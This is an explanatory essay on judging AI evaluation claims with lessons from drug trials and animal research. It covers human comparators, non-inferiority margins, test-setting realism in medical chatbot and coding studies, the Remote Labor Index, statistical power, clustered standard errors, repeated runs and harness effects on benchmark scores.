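FDA now asks for two figures: the old drug's whole benefit over placebo, and the largest part of that benefit that doctors could accept losing. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to a draft of this policy because it considered the second figure subjective. It argued that a drug should only have to beat placebo. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA finalised the policy without a new definition.

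The figure is subjective, but I see no way for a charity or hospital to avoid that judgement, and writing the figure down in advance at least lets others dispute it. Small losses can also add up. If each version of the tenant system only has to come within five points of the previous one, three successive versions could all pass and together lose 15 of the advisers' 20 points. Because AI models change so often, it is safer to keep comparing new versions with the human advisers.

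### When a weak comparator is the right one

Many people who might use an AI system have no expert to turn to, so for them the relevant comparison is with no help. The original tenant system helped 41% of tenants, which is worse than an adviser (51%) but better than no help (31%). Drug regulators recognise both comparisons. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) separates the aim of showing that a drug would beat a placebo from the aim of showing that it is not inferior to an existing drug.

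Nori and colleagues make a similar argument for their system, which they think could help clinicians in remote and under-resourced places. Comparing it with a lone generalist is fair in that setting. But a rural doctor can usually still open a textbook or phone a colleague, so this doesn't justify the ban on outside resources. The system also needed tests costing an average of about $2,400 per case to reach 80% accuracy, and a remote clinic may not have the scanner or laboratory to run them.

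It is better to measure what happens locally with and without the system. Handler describes a deployment in Kenya in which an AI tool from OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health reviewed urgent care visits and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Showing this did not require testing whether the tool could beat a specialist in Boston. However, a weak comparator is no longer the right one if a council or hospital cuts its existing experts because it has the system.

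### Questions to ask of a better-than-human claim

- Who were the people, how many took part, and would anyone hire them to do this task?
- How did the researchers recruit and pay them, and did they have a reason to try hard?
- How much time did they have, and what could they look up? What tools and how many attempts did the system have?
- Is the human score an average, the best individual or a team result? How many individuals beat the system?
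- Did people and system get the same cases in the same form, and did the same graders mark both by the same rule?
- If the claim is that the system is "as good as" people, how large a shortfall did the researchers accept, and did they decide this before seeing the results?
- Who would do the work if nobody deployed the system, and did the study compare the system with them?

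## Checking whether the test resembles the setting

Even when an AI system competes against the right people under fair rules, it may win only because the test leaves out whatever makes the real task hard. Animal researchers know this problem well. Stroke is largely a disease of old people, many of whom have high blood pressure, but researchers have tended to test stroke drugs on young, healthy animals. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, point out that studies in healthy animals overestimate the benefit and many experimental stroke treatments work less well in patients with high blood pressure. According to *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, tests in rodents with normal blood pressure may have raised false hopes for NXY-059, AstraZeneca's failed stroke drug.

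The timing of treatment can differ between the test and the setting as much as the patients do. The stroke drug tirilazad worked in animals that received it within 10 minutes of the stroke, sooner than almost any patient could get treatment. The clinical trials, in which patients received it within five hours, failed. The delay may not be the only reason, but a result at 10 minutes is weak evidence of what happens at five hours. Researchers also commonly give experimental multiple sclerosis drugs to animals some days before symptoms begin, when no doctor could yet identify a human patient.

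Researchers make these choices for practical reasons. Old animals are expensive to keep and often frail, and studying a long illness prolongs the animals' suffering. The choices are also common. Several of the reviews that Ineichen and colleagues collected for *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* included criticism of unrealistic experimental conditions, and *A precision approach to translational research in acute lung injury* describes the same reliance on young, healthy and genetically identical animals in lung research.

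An animal model has face validity if it resembles the human disease, such as by having similar symptoms. It has predictive validity if treatments that work in the animal also work in patients, and treatments that fail in the animal also fail in patients. An expert can judge face validity by inspecting the model, but establishing predictive validity requires results from patients. Similarly, an AI benchmark made of lifelike customer complaints has face validity, but it has predictive validity only if systems that score well on it also handle real complaints well.

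Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga, who want research to move to human-based methods, think better-matched animals would improve translation only modestly, because species differences would remain. AI testing has no species gap, so AI evaluators have more to gain from fixing the remaining mismatches between test and setting.

### Medical chatbots with and without a user

The clearest evidence of a mismatch in AI testing comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as looking after themselves or going to hospital. Some participants, chosen at random, had help from one of three language models. The control group could use any source they liked. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios to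 the models alone.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. A developer who had seen only the 94.9% figure would have expected a large benefit, but the study detected none.

The second row shows that the models alone chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so that score had much less room to fall when people got involved. Someone with a bad headache probably needs to know whether to go to hospital more than what the condition is called. Choosing 94.9% as the headline figure therefore made the models look more useful than they were, even when tested without users.

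Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests that are easier to run would have revealed the problem. Neither standard benchmarks of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures. The simulated conversations had face validity, since they look much more like real use than an exam does, but they lacked predictive validity.

The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024. Current models are far more capable and may be better at drawing out details that patients forget to mention, so the 34.5% does not predict the result for a 2026 chatbot. But a model that already identifies 95% of conditions on its own has little room to raise that score. Any large gain for users would have to come from how the model deals with people, which the score does not measure.

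The participants also worked from scenarios and were not ill. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to try hard, but they may be frightened or in pain, so the results could be better or worse with them.

### Where the correct answers went

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each difference between the test and its use mattered in this study, by starting from the benchmark result and making the conditions more realistic one step at a time.

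| Conditions | Correct condition identified | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's wording, single message | 95% | |
| Patient's wording, single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient's wording, several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Person using the model gives the answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops concern what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which evaluators can check with conversations alone. For example, they could collect messages from patients and see whether the model does worse on them. The last drop concerns outcome assumptions, such as that people will accept a correct answer. Checking those requires data on what people do after the conversation. The two kinds account for 31 and 30 points, so Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

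The last 30 points in that split are less certain because nobody measured them directly. Raman and colleagues subtracted the first two drops from the total and attributed the remainder to outcome assumptions. The remainder will include people who ignored a correct answer or picked the wrong one from a list of possibilities, along with anything else the first two steps did not capture.

The split also depends on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, and a rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. In the last step, the success rate fell from 64% to 34%, so about 47% of the correct answers were lost between the model and the person. If people would lose the same share however the conversation was worded, putting that step first would lower the rate from 95% to about 50%. The human step would then account for about 45 of the 61 points, and the patient's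 wording and the longer conversation would together account for only 16. Better benchmarks could then close about a quarter of the gap instead of half.

In either order, the step from the model to the person is the largest. That conclusion seems safer than any particular percentage, and Raman and colleagues say the numbers may not generalise beyond this study. They also call the 34% deployment performance, which goes too far for a controlled study in which people worked through scenarios.

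### Code that passes its tests

Research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that programming is not much of an exception, though Raman and colleagues treat it as one. They think coding tests represent real use because evaluators can reproduce the working environment in a sandbox, whereas they cannot reproduce a patient.

METR studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people had reported in open-source software. A model writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether it works. In a real project, the change also has to satisfy the maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into the software. METR therefore asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were ordinary submissions, without telling them which came from an AI.

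The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark score. Some rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the software or did not fix the reported problem.

Both of those figures allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR had also slipped in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had actually accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used that rate as the standard, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap would have been 35 points, and disagreements among human reviewers would have been counted as failures by the models. Anyone who makes a test more realistic needs to put human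 work through it too, because the old human score no longer applies.

METR stresses that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks that better prompting and feedback could fix many of the problems. The study therefore shows that the benchmark score overstates how much of the models' work is ready to use, but not that the models cannot meet the maintainers' standards. Having maintainers judge the work made the study more realistic than the benchmark, but like the benchmark it gave the models no chance to revise rejected work. This made the models look worse than they would in use, so unrealistic tests do not always favour AI. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

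### The Remote Labor Index

Another approach is to build the benchmark from work that clients have already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI did this with the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the benchmark as 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the platform Upwork, such as 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

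The best automation rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. Clark (2026) reported 16.1% in *Import AI 464* early that month, while Scale Labs lists 15.8%, a difference of roughly one project. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The record is probably higher now, since Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, an analyst's essay from November, assumes that AI can already complete whole remote-work projects without help.

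Some of the rise came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that for the July results, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. The budget also rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A business that wanted the work done would choose conditions closer to those in July. The original 2.5% therefore probably understated what the models of 2025 could do, and the sixfold increase probably overstates how much the models themselves improved.

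Brand and Burnham reported that in February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks on which models now match experts, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The 70-point gap can't be attributed to realism alone, because the two benchmarks also contain different work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index has more multimedia work, because its evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result, and models are weaker at multimedia than at text. To isolate the effect of realism, evaluators have to keep the tasks the same and change only the conditions, as METR did when it replaced the automated grader with maintainers.

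Guesses about which features of the real work matter can also be wrong. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken a freelancer, the models did no worse on the long ones. Length had been a plausible explanation for the models' difficulty, because the projects take people 29 hours on average, against seven for GDPval tasks. The models could finish in minutes some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

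The benchmark's projects are real, but the agents do them under partly artificial conditions. Its builders left out work that involves dealing directly with a client, and they cut 550 candidate projects to 240 by keeping only those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. A freelancer can ask the client to clarify a vague brief, but the AI agent gets one brief and submits one result, as in GDPval. For this reason, Brand and Burnham think high scores on such benchmarks would show that workers can delegate many tasks to AI, not that AI can take over their whole jobs.

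Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge. The center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. But the judge passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 8.3%. One bathroom design shows how a judge could go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help someone choose between two models, but not decide whether either was good enough.

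### Taking test cases from real use

The most direct remedy is to draw test cases at random from the requests the system will receive, including the confused and hopeless ones. Raman and colleagues cite work by Hager and colleagues in which language models that had done well on medical licensing exams did up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records. No patient took part in that comparison, so real inputs alone can reveal part of the mismatch.

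Benchmark builders seldom sample this way. They usually remove cases with missing information, because those are hard to mark, and they may also look for difficult cases. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, whose builders used language models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how unrepresentative this had made the tasks. APEX-Agents is more realistic in another way, because the relevant documents are mixed in with duplicates and half-finished projects, as they would be on an ordinary office computer.

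If a test has the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions, arithmetic can correct the score. Suppose the system for tenants facing eviction gets 90% of typed notices right and 60% of photographed ones. On a benchmark in which 90% of the notices are typed, it scores 87%. If only 40% of the notices that tenants send are typed, the expected score in use is (0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 60%), or 72%. A charity could work this out without running a new test if it knew what share of its tenants' notices are typed. The correction is impossible if the benchmark has no photographed notices.

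Raman and colleagues say that a few samples from the real setting are enough to check task assumptions, which is true for common differences, but a small sample can miss rare ones. Fifty letters from tenants would certainly reveal that many are photographs. But if 2% of letters are of some unusual and dangerous kind, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none. A hospital or charity that is worried about a rare kind of case has to look for such cases and test them separately.

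### Writing down what a benchmark assumes

Raman and colleagues also propose a form called a BenchmarkCard. The people who build a benchmark fill in one part, stating facts such as who wrote the questions. Anyone who is thinking of deploying a system then fills in the other part, comparing those facts with their own setting. This is a shortened version of their example, which uses the benchmark from the study by Bean and colleagues:

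| Question | In the benchmark | When patients use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced physicians | Patients, in their own words |
| Is all the necessary information there? | Yes | Patients may leave things out or get them wrong |
| Is it one message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The patient |
| What counts as success? | The model picks the right answer | The result depends on what the patient does |

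The form takes little effort to fill in, and a hospital using it would have seen that the 94.9% came from conditions unlike its own in almost every row. It is also sensible to have the benchmark's builders describe the test and the hospital describe its setting, because the builders cannot foresee every use and a hospital cannot easily find out how someone else wrote the questions.

However, a list of mismatches does not show which ones matter. Before seeing the data, few people could have said whether patients' wording or the longer conversation would reduce accuracy more. Finding out requires tests that change one condition at a time, which Raman and colleagues include in a longer staged procedure. They also say that nobody has yet validated BenchmarkCards. Filling one in could become a formality, and there is no evidence so far that people who use the cards make better decisions.

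### Varying the conditions

A test that closely copies one setting may not predict results well in another. Animal researchers have run into this problem because they traditionally keep everything in an experiment the same, including the animals' strain, age, diet and housing. Standardisation makes a drug's effect easier to see, but the result then applies to one laboratory's conditions, and another laboratory with slightly different mice may get a different result.

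In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) compared simulated experiments in a single laboratory with ones that divided the same number of animals among several. They based the simulations on 440 animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. With two to four laboratories, a study's margin of error included the true effect more often, by up to 42 percentage points.

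Adding animals in a single laboratory made the estimates even less accurate, because more animals only narrow the margin of error around the effect in that laboratory, which may be unusual.

An AI evaluator can apply this without using more cases. The evaluator could take 250 cases from each of four hospitals and vary how people phrase the question, instead of taking 1,000 cases from one hospital with one style of prompt. The overall score would then be a better guide to how the system would perform at a fifth hospital. If the scores at the four hospitals were 81%, 79%, 80% and 52%, staff at the fifth hospital would want to know what was different about the fourth before relying on the average of 73%.

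Varied conditions also tend to produce less impressive results. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* found smaller treatment effects in animal studies that several laboratories ran together than in single-laboratory studies of the same treatments. The joint studies tended to be more rigorous too, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to variety.

### Whether lower scores mean better tests

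Making animal studies more realistic seems to have a similar effect. *Testing the limits* (Sueur, MacLellan and Lalu, 2024) showed that treatment effects shrink when researchers make the studies more like the clinical setting, by about as much as one would expect from removing bias. Sueur and colleagues take this, like the smaller effects in careful studies, as evidence of a real gap between species, but in both cases the smaller effects may instead be better predictions.

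The detail about bias makes better prediction the more likely explanation, but smaller effects alone don't show that realistic studies are better at telling good drugs from bad ones. For example, conventional animal studies might find that a drug that helps patients reduces damage by 40%, and that a drug that doesn't help them reduces it by 35%. If realistic studies give 20% and 2%, both effects have shrunk, but the difference between the drugs is now obvious. If they give 20% and 17%, both effects have shrunk and it is no easier to choose between the drugs.

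Checking this requires drugs whose results in patients are already known. In *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?*, Berg, Härvelid and colleagues (2024) compared animal studies of approved multiple sclerosis drugs with animal studies of drugs that had failed in clinical trials.

AI evaluators could copy the design. Lower scores alone don't show that a new benchmark is more realistic, because harder or messier benchmarks nearly always give lower scores, and so would a vague question with an arbitrary answer key. To show that a new benchmark is an improvement, its builders could take systems that organisations have already deployed, some successfully and some not, and check whether the new scores separate the two groups better than the old ones did. Bean and colleagues did something close to this when they compared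 simulated patients with real people. The simulated patients made the test more lifelike, but its results did not predict the failures with real people.

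## Checking sample size, repeated runs and replication

A test with the right comparator and realistic conditions can still give the wrong answer if it is too small. A small study can miss a real effect, and when it does find one, it usually makes the effect look larger than it is.

### How small studies exaggerate

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a new version of its system for tenants facing eviction is better than the old one. Unknown to the charity, the old version leads to a good outcome for 41% of tenants and the new one would for 46%. The charity tries each version on 100 randomly chosen tenants. In a trial this size, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about seven percentage points.

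Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if two equally good versions would show a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Here, the difference must be about 14 points. The true benefit is five points, so the charity can get a significant result only if chance raises the measured difference by about nine more points or above.

| Tenants in each group | Chance of detecting the five-point benefit | Smallest benefit that counts as significant | Average benefit in trials that find one |
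|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 14 points | 17 points |
| 400 | 30% | 7 points | 9 points |
| 1,540 | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

The second column is the trial's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With 11% power, the charity will probably miss the benefit, and if it does detect it, its estimate will on average be more than three times the true figure. Choosing the best of many variants inflates the score in a similar way.

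Low power also means that a larger share of positive results are false. Suppose the charity tests 100 changes to its system, of which 10 bring a five-point benefit and 90 do nothing. With 1,540 tenants per group, it will detect about eight of the good changes, and about two of the useless ones will look beneficial by chance. With 100 per group, it will detect only one good change, but about two useless ones will still look beneficial, so most of its apparent successes will be worthless.

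Neuroscience is the standard example of this problem. In an influential analysis of 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of similar studies, the median power of the studies was 21%. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same data and found that power varied too much between subfields for one median to describe it. Power was especially low in studies linking single genes to traits, and in meta-analyses that had found no effect.

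That last group needs careful interpretation, because a study can't have high power to detect an effect that doesn't exist. But the original figure may also be too high in some cases, because it is calculated as if the pooled effect were the true one. If small studies have exaggerated that effect, their real power is lower.

### Retesting the ALS drugs

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. By 2008, at least 50 papers had described treatments that prolonged the lives of mice with a form of the disease. Only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, and it gave them perhaps two more months.

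Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008) offered an explanation in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*. Their institute had tested more than 70 drugs on 18,000 of these mice and found none that worked. To see how much mouse lifespans vary by chance, they had a computer randomly assign the records of untreated mice to imaginary "treatment" and "control" groups. They then counted how often the two groups' average lifespans differed by more than 5%.

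With four mice per group, 58% of these imaginary trials showed an apparent effect, although no mouse had received a drug. The rate fell to 36% when Scott and colleagues left out mice that had died of other causes or had too few copies of the faulty gene. Splitting littermates between the groups lowered it to 30%. With these precautions and 24 mice per group, it was close to zero. Without the exclusions, false effects were still too common even with 50 mice per group.

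Most of the published studies used between five and ten mice per group. Of 81 published effects, 69 were small enough to be noise. That is a high estimate, because 24 of the 69 would have stood out from the noise if the researchers had made the right exclusions, but most papers did not discuss exclusions.

Scott and colleagues then retested eight of the drugs in larger, better-controlled trials. These are some of the results:

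| Drug | Mice per group, original study | Longer life, original study | Mice per group, retest | Longer life, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Creatine | 12 | 19.8% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 15.8% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 10.7% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole | 8 | 10.4% | 40 | 2.0% |

None of the retests found a significant benefit, although by Scott and colleagues' calculation each had a better than 90% chance of detecting the published effect. The retests could have missed small benefits, because reliably detecting a 3% difference in lifespan would take more than 200 mice per group. Even riluzole, which helps patients a little, showed no significant benefit when retested. The disease in these mice may also be so aggressive that hardly any drug could slow it. Still, three of the retested drugs, creatine, minocycline and celecoxib, later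 failed in patients.

Acting on small studies can be expensive. A mouse study and a small trial in patients both reported longer survival with lithium. Three larger trials, which together cost well over $100 million, then found no benefit, and other laboratories could not reproduce the mouse result.

An AI evaluator can easily copy the imaginary trials by running the same model several times and comparing the runs as if they came from different models. If two runs of one model often differ by three points, a three-point lead over a competitor is weak evidence that the model is better. Evaluators also exclude data. They may have good reason to drop a question with a wrong answer key or a run that crashed, but they need to set the rule before they know which system it favours.

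### How many questions or patients a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have asked. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a score of 80% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points, so the interval extends about 14 points either way and the system's true ability could be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The formula is only approximate for so few questions, but a more accurate one would not make the interval much narrower. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions, which here means 120.

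Comparing two systems takes more questions than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs this many questions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true scores:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Distinguishing a score of 90% from one of 93% requires 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 questions per system. Many leaderboards use a few hundred questions to rank models whose scores differ by about this much.

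Large differences are much easier to detect. Microsoft's diagnostic system scored about 80% and the physicians about 20%, and a dozen or so cases each would probably have been enough to show that gap. A larger sample would not have resolved the doubts about that study, which concern who the physicians were and how they had to work.

Studies of rare outcomes need the most patients. Suppose an AI tool reduces the share of patients who have a bad outcome from 2.0% to 1.5%. Many hospitals would consider preventing a quarter of bad outcomes a great success. By the same formula, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to detect this reduction. It would compare roughly 216 bad outcomes in one group with 162 in the other. A trial of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics had a similarly low rate of bad outcomes.

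### Questions and patients that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question or patient adds independent information. Reading tests break this assumption when they have several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Patients of the same doctor also tend to have similar results.

Miller's correction adds a term for this similarity:

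clustered standard error = √(standard error² + *S* / *n*²)

To find *S*, take each pair of questions from the same group, subtract the average score from each question's score, and multiply the two differences. Then add up the products for all the pairs and double the total. If questions in a group tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together, *S* is positive and the error grows. If their scores are unrelated, *S* is close to zero.

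Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large, so its 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction made little difference, so the number of questions alone is not enough to tell how much grouping matters.

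When a trial assigns whole groups of people, researchers usually multiply the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the trial of the AI tool assigns whole clinics to use it or not, with 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of just 0.01. The multiplier is 1.99, so the trial needs about 21,500 patients in each arm instead of 10,800.

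Human baselines have the same problem. If five doctors answer 60 questions each, the 300 answers still come from only five doctors.

### Giving both systems the same questions

Evaluators can often use far fewer questions if they give both systems the same ones and analyse the difference in scores on each. If both systems do badly on the same questions, an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and hardly affects the gap between them. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever it is practical.

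For right-or-wrong answers, the number of shared questions depends on how often exactly one of the two systems is right. If that share is *D* and the true difference between the scores is *d*, the formula becomes:

*n* = 7.85 × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

These are the numbers for distinguishing 90% from 93%:

| Questions that exactly one system gets right | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|
| 15.6% (no tendency to fail on the same questions) | 1,350 |
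| 7% | 600 |
| 4% | 340 |

Evaluators who run two models on the same benchmark have the data for a paired analysis. Readers who see only the overall scores can't do one, which is a good reason for developers to publish results question by question. Pairing also works for comparing people with a system, if both answer the same questions. Pairing is harder in trials, because a tenant can't fight the same eviction both with and without the system.

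### What repeated runs can fix

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 56 medical benchmarks for language models and found that 57% reported only single runs. Another 30% reported the average and spread of several runs but no statistical test.

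If the questions are independent, the standard error from a single run already includes the randomness in the model's answers, so one run on 5,000 questions can be quite precise. Leaving out the standard error is a more serious problem than running the test only once, because readers then can't tell a real lead from one due to chance.

Repeated runs reduce the error that comes from the model's randomness, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% to 100%. Compared with running each question once, running it twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

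On 300 such questions, one run would give a score accurate to within 5.7 points either way, and four runs would narrow that to 4.0. Asking 1,200 different questions once each would require the same number of answers and narrow it to 2.8. Adding questions is therefore usually better than repeating runs, but good new questions may be expensive to write, while another run takes only computing time.

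Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness of its answers, to make repeated runs agree. At a lower temperature, a model that would have answered a question correctly 60% of the time may answer it correctly every time, and one that would have been correct 40% of the time may never be. The runs then agree, but the score can depend even more on which questions the evaluator happened to choose. Users may also be running the model at a different temperature from the one tested.

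Repeated runs can also show whether a model fails on the same questions each time, which matters to users but does not affect its average score. A score of 80% could mean that the model always answers the same 80% of questions correctly, or that it has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If each question were asked five times, the first model would answer 80% of them correctly every time, and the second only 33% (0.8⁵). A business could send the questions the first model gets wrong to a person, but with the second it would not know which answers to distrust.

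### When the harness changes the score

No number of runs with one harness can show how a model would score with another. For example, GPT-6 Astra got very different scores with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals players have to discover by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

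GPT-6.2 Astra showed the same pattern. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one, which Faisal (2026) calls a provider adapter in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Difference | 7.6 points | 0.1 points | |

Changing the harness affected the scores far more than changing the model did. With the adapted harness, both models scored almost as high as possible, so anyone who looked only at those scores would conclude that they were equally good at such puzzles. On the standard harness, the newer model was clearly ahead.

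Constantin's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model, because a weak model might do badly with either harness. Someone would have to run several models of different ability with both harnesses to separate the effects of model and harness. According to EconoTimes (2026), the 62.7% came from a run at maximum reasoning effort, and the 99.9% run apparently used a lower setting. If extra effort helps, the harness may matter even more than the table suggests.

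The right harness depends on what the score is for. A common harness is useful for comparing models from different companies, though it may suit some models better than others. An adapted harness better shows what a model can do with good support. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs its score with the harness its users will have. A company that buys access to a model and builds its own software around it may therefore need to run the test itself.

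How a developer trains a model is another source of variation, and is much harder to measure. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that the largest models are so expensive to train that developers can do it only once. Researchers therefore test ideas on smaller models and assume that the results carry over. This sometimes works well. In one case, researchers accurately predicted a large model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions often fail when the training data or other parts of the method change.

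A hospital buying a finished model can mostly ignore differences between training runs, since it will use that model and not a retrained copy. The differences matter for a claim that a training method makes models safer, because one trained model is only one sample of what the method produces, however many questions the model answers.

### Replication across laboratories

A replication needs to be larger than the study it checks. If the first study's result was only just significant, a repeat of the same size has about a 50% chance of being significant too, even if the first estimate was exactly right. If the true effect is half as large as the first study reported, the repeat needs about four times the planned sample to reach its intended power.

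Repeating a study in the same place can also repeat the peculiarities of that place. In a multi-laboratory animal study, several laboratories therefore test the same treatment under a shared protocol, with common rules for assigning animals and measuring results. As described earlier, such studies tend to find smaller effects than single-laboratory ones, and Sueur cites work by Rotter and colleagues that found the same. Some teams also deliberately vary conditions within one laboratory, for example by splitting an experiment into batches with animals of different ages.

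Testing at several hospitals gives a more precise estimate of a system's average accuracy. Suppose a diagnostic system averages 80% accuracy across all hospitals, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of six percentage points between hospitals. The squared standard error of the estimated average is then the square of that standard deviation divided by the number of hospitals tested, plus the squared error from the limited number of cases.

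| Hospitals | Cases in total | Uncertainty about the average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12.0 points either way |
| 1 | 4,000 | 11.8 points either way |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6.4 points either way |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.5 points either way |

Quadrupling the cases at one hospital barely reduces the uncertainty, while spreading the original 1,000 cases over four hospitals nearly halves it. These figures assume that the evaluator knows how much hospitals vary, which requires data from several of them. They also describe the average across hospitals, and any particular hospital could still be 12 points above or below it.

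The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network, funded by the US government, is the most ambitious use of this approach in stroke research. Six laboratories tested six candidate treatments on 2,615 rodents. They assigned treatments at random and scored the animals without knowing which treatment each had received. The rodents included young, old, obese and hypertensive animals of both sexes, to reflect some of the variety among patients that earlier studies had left out.

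The network tested the six candidates in four stages. After each one, it compared the results with limits set in advance, so that it could stop testing a treatment that was clearly working or clearly not. Stopping early saves animals and money, and the preset limits prevent researchers from stopping whenever the numbers look good. Only uric acid passed the limit for showing a benefit.

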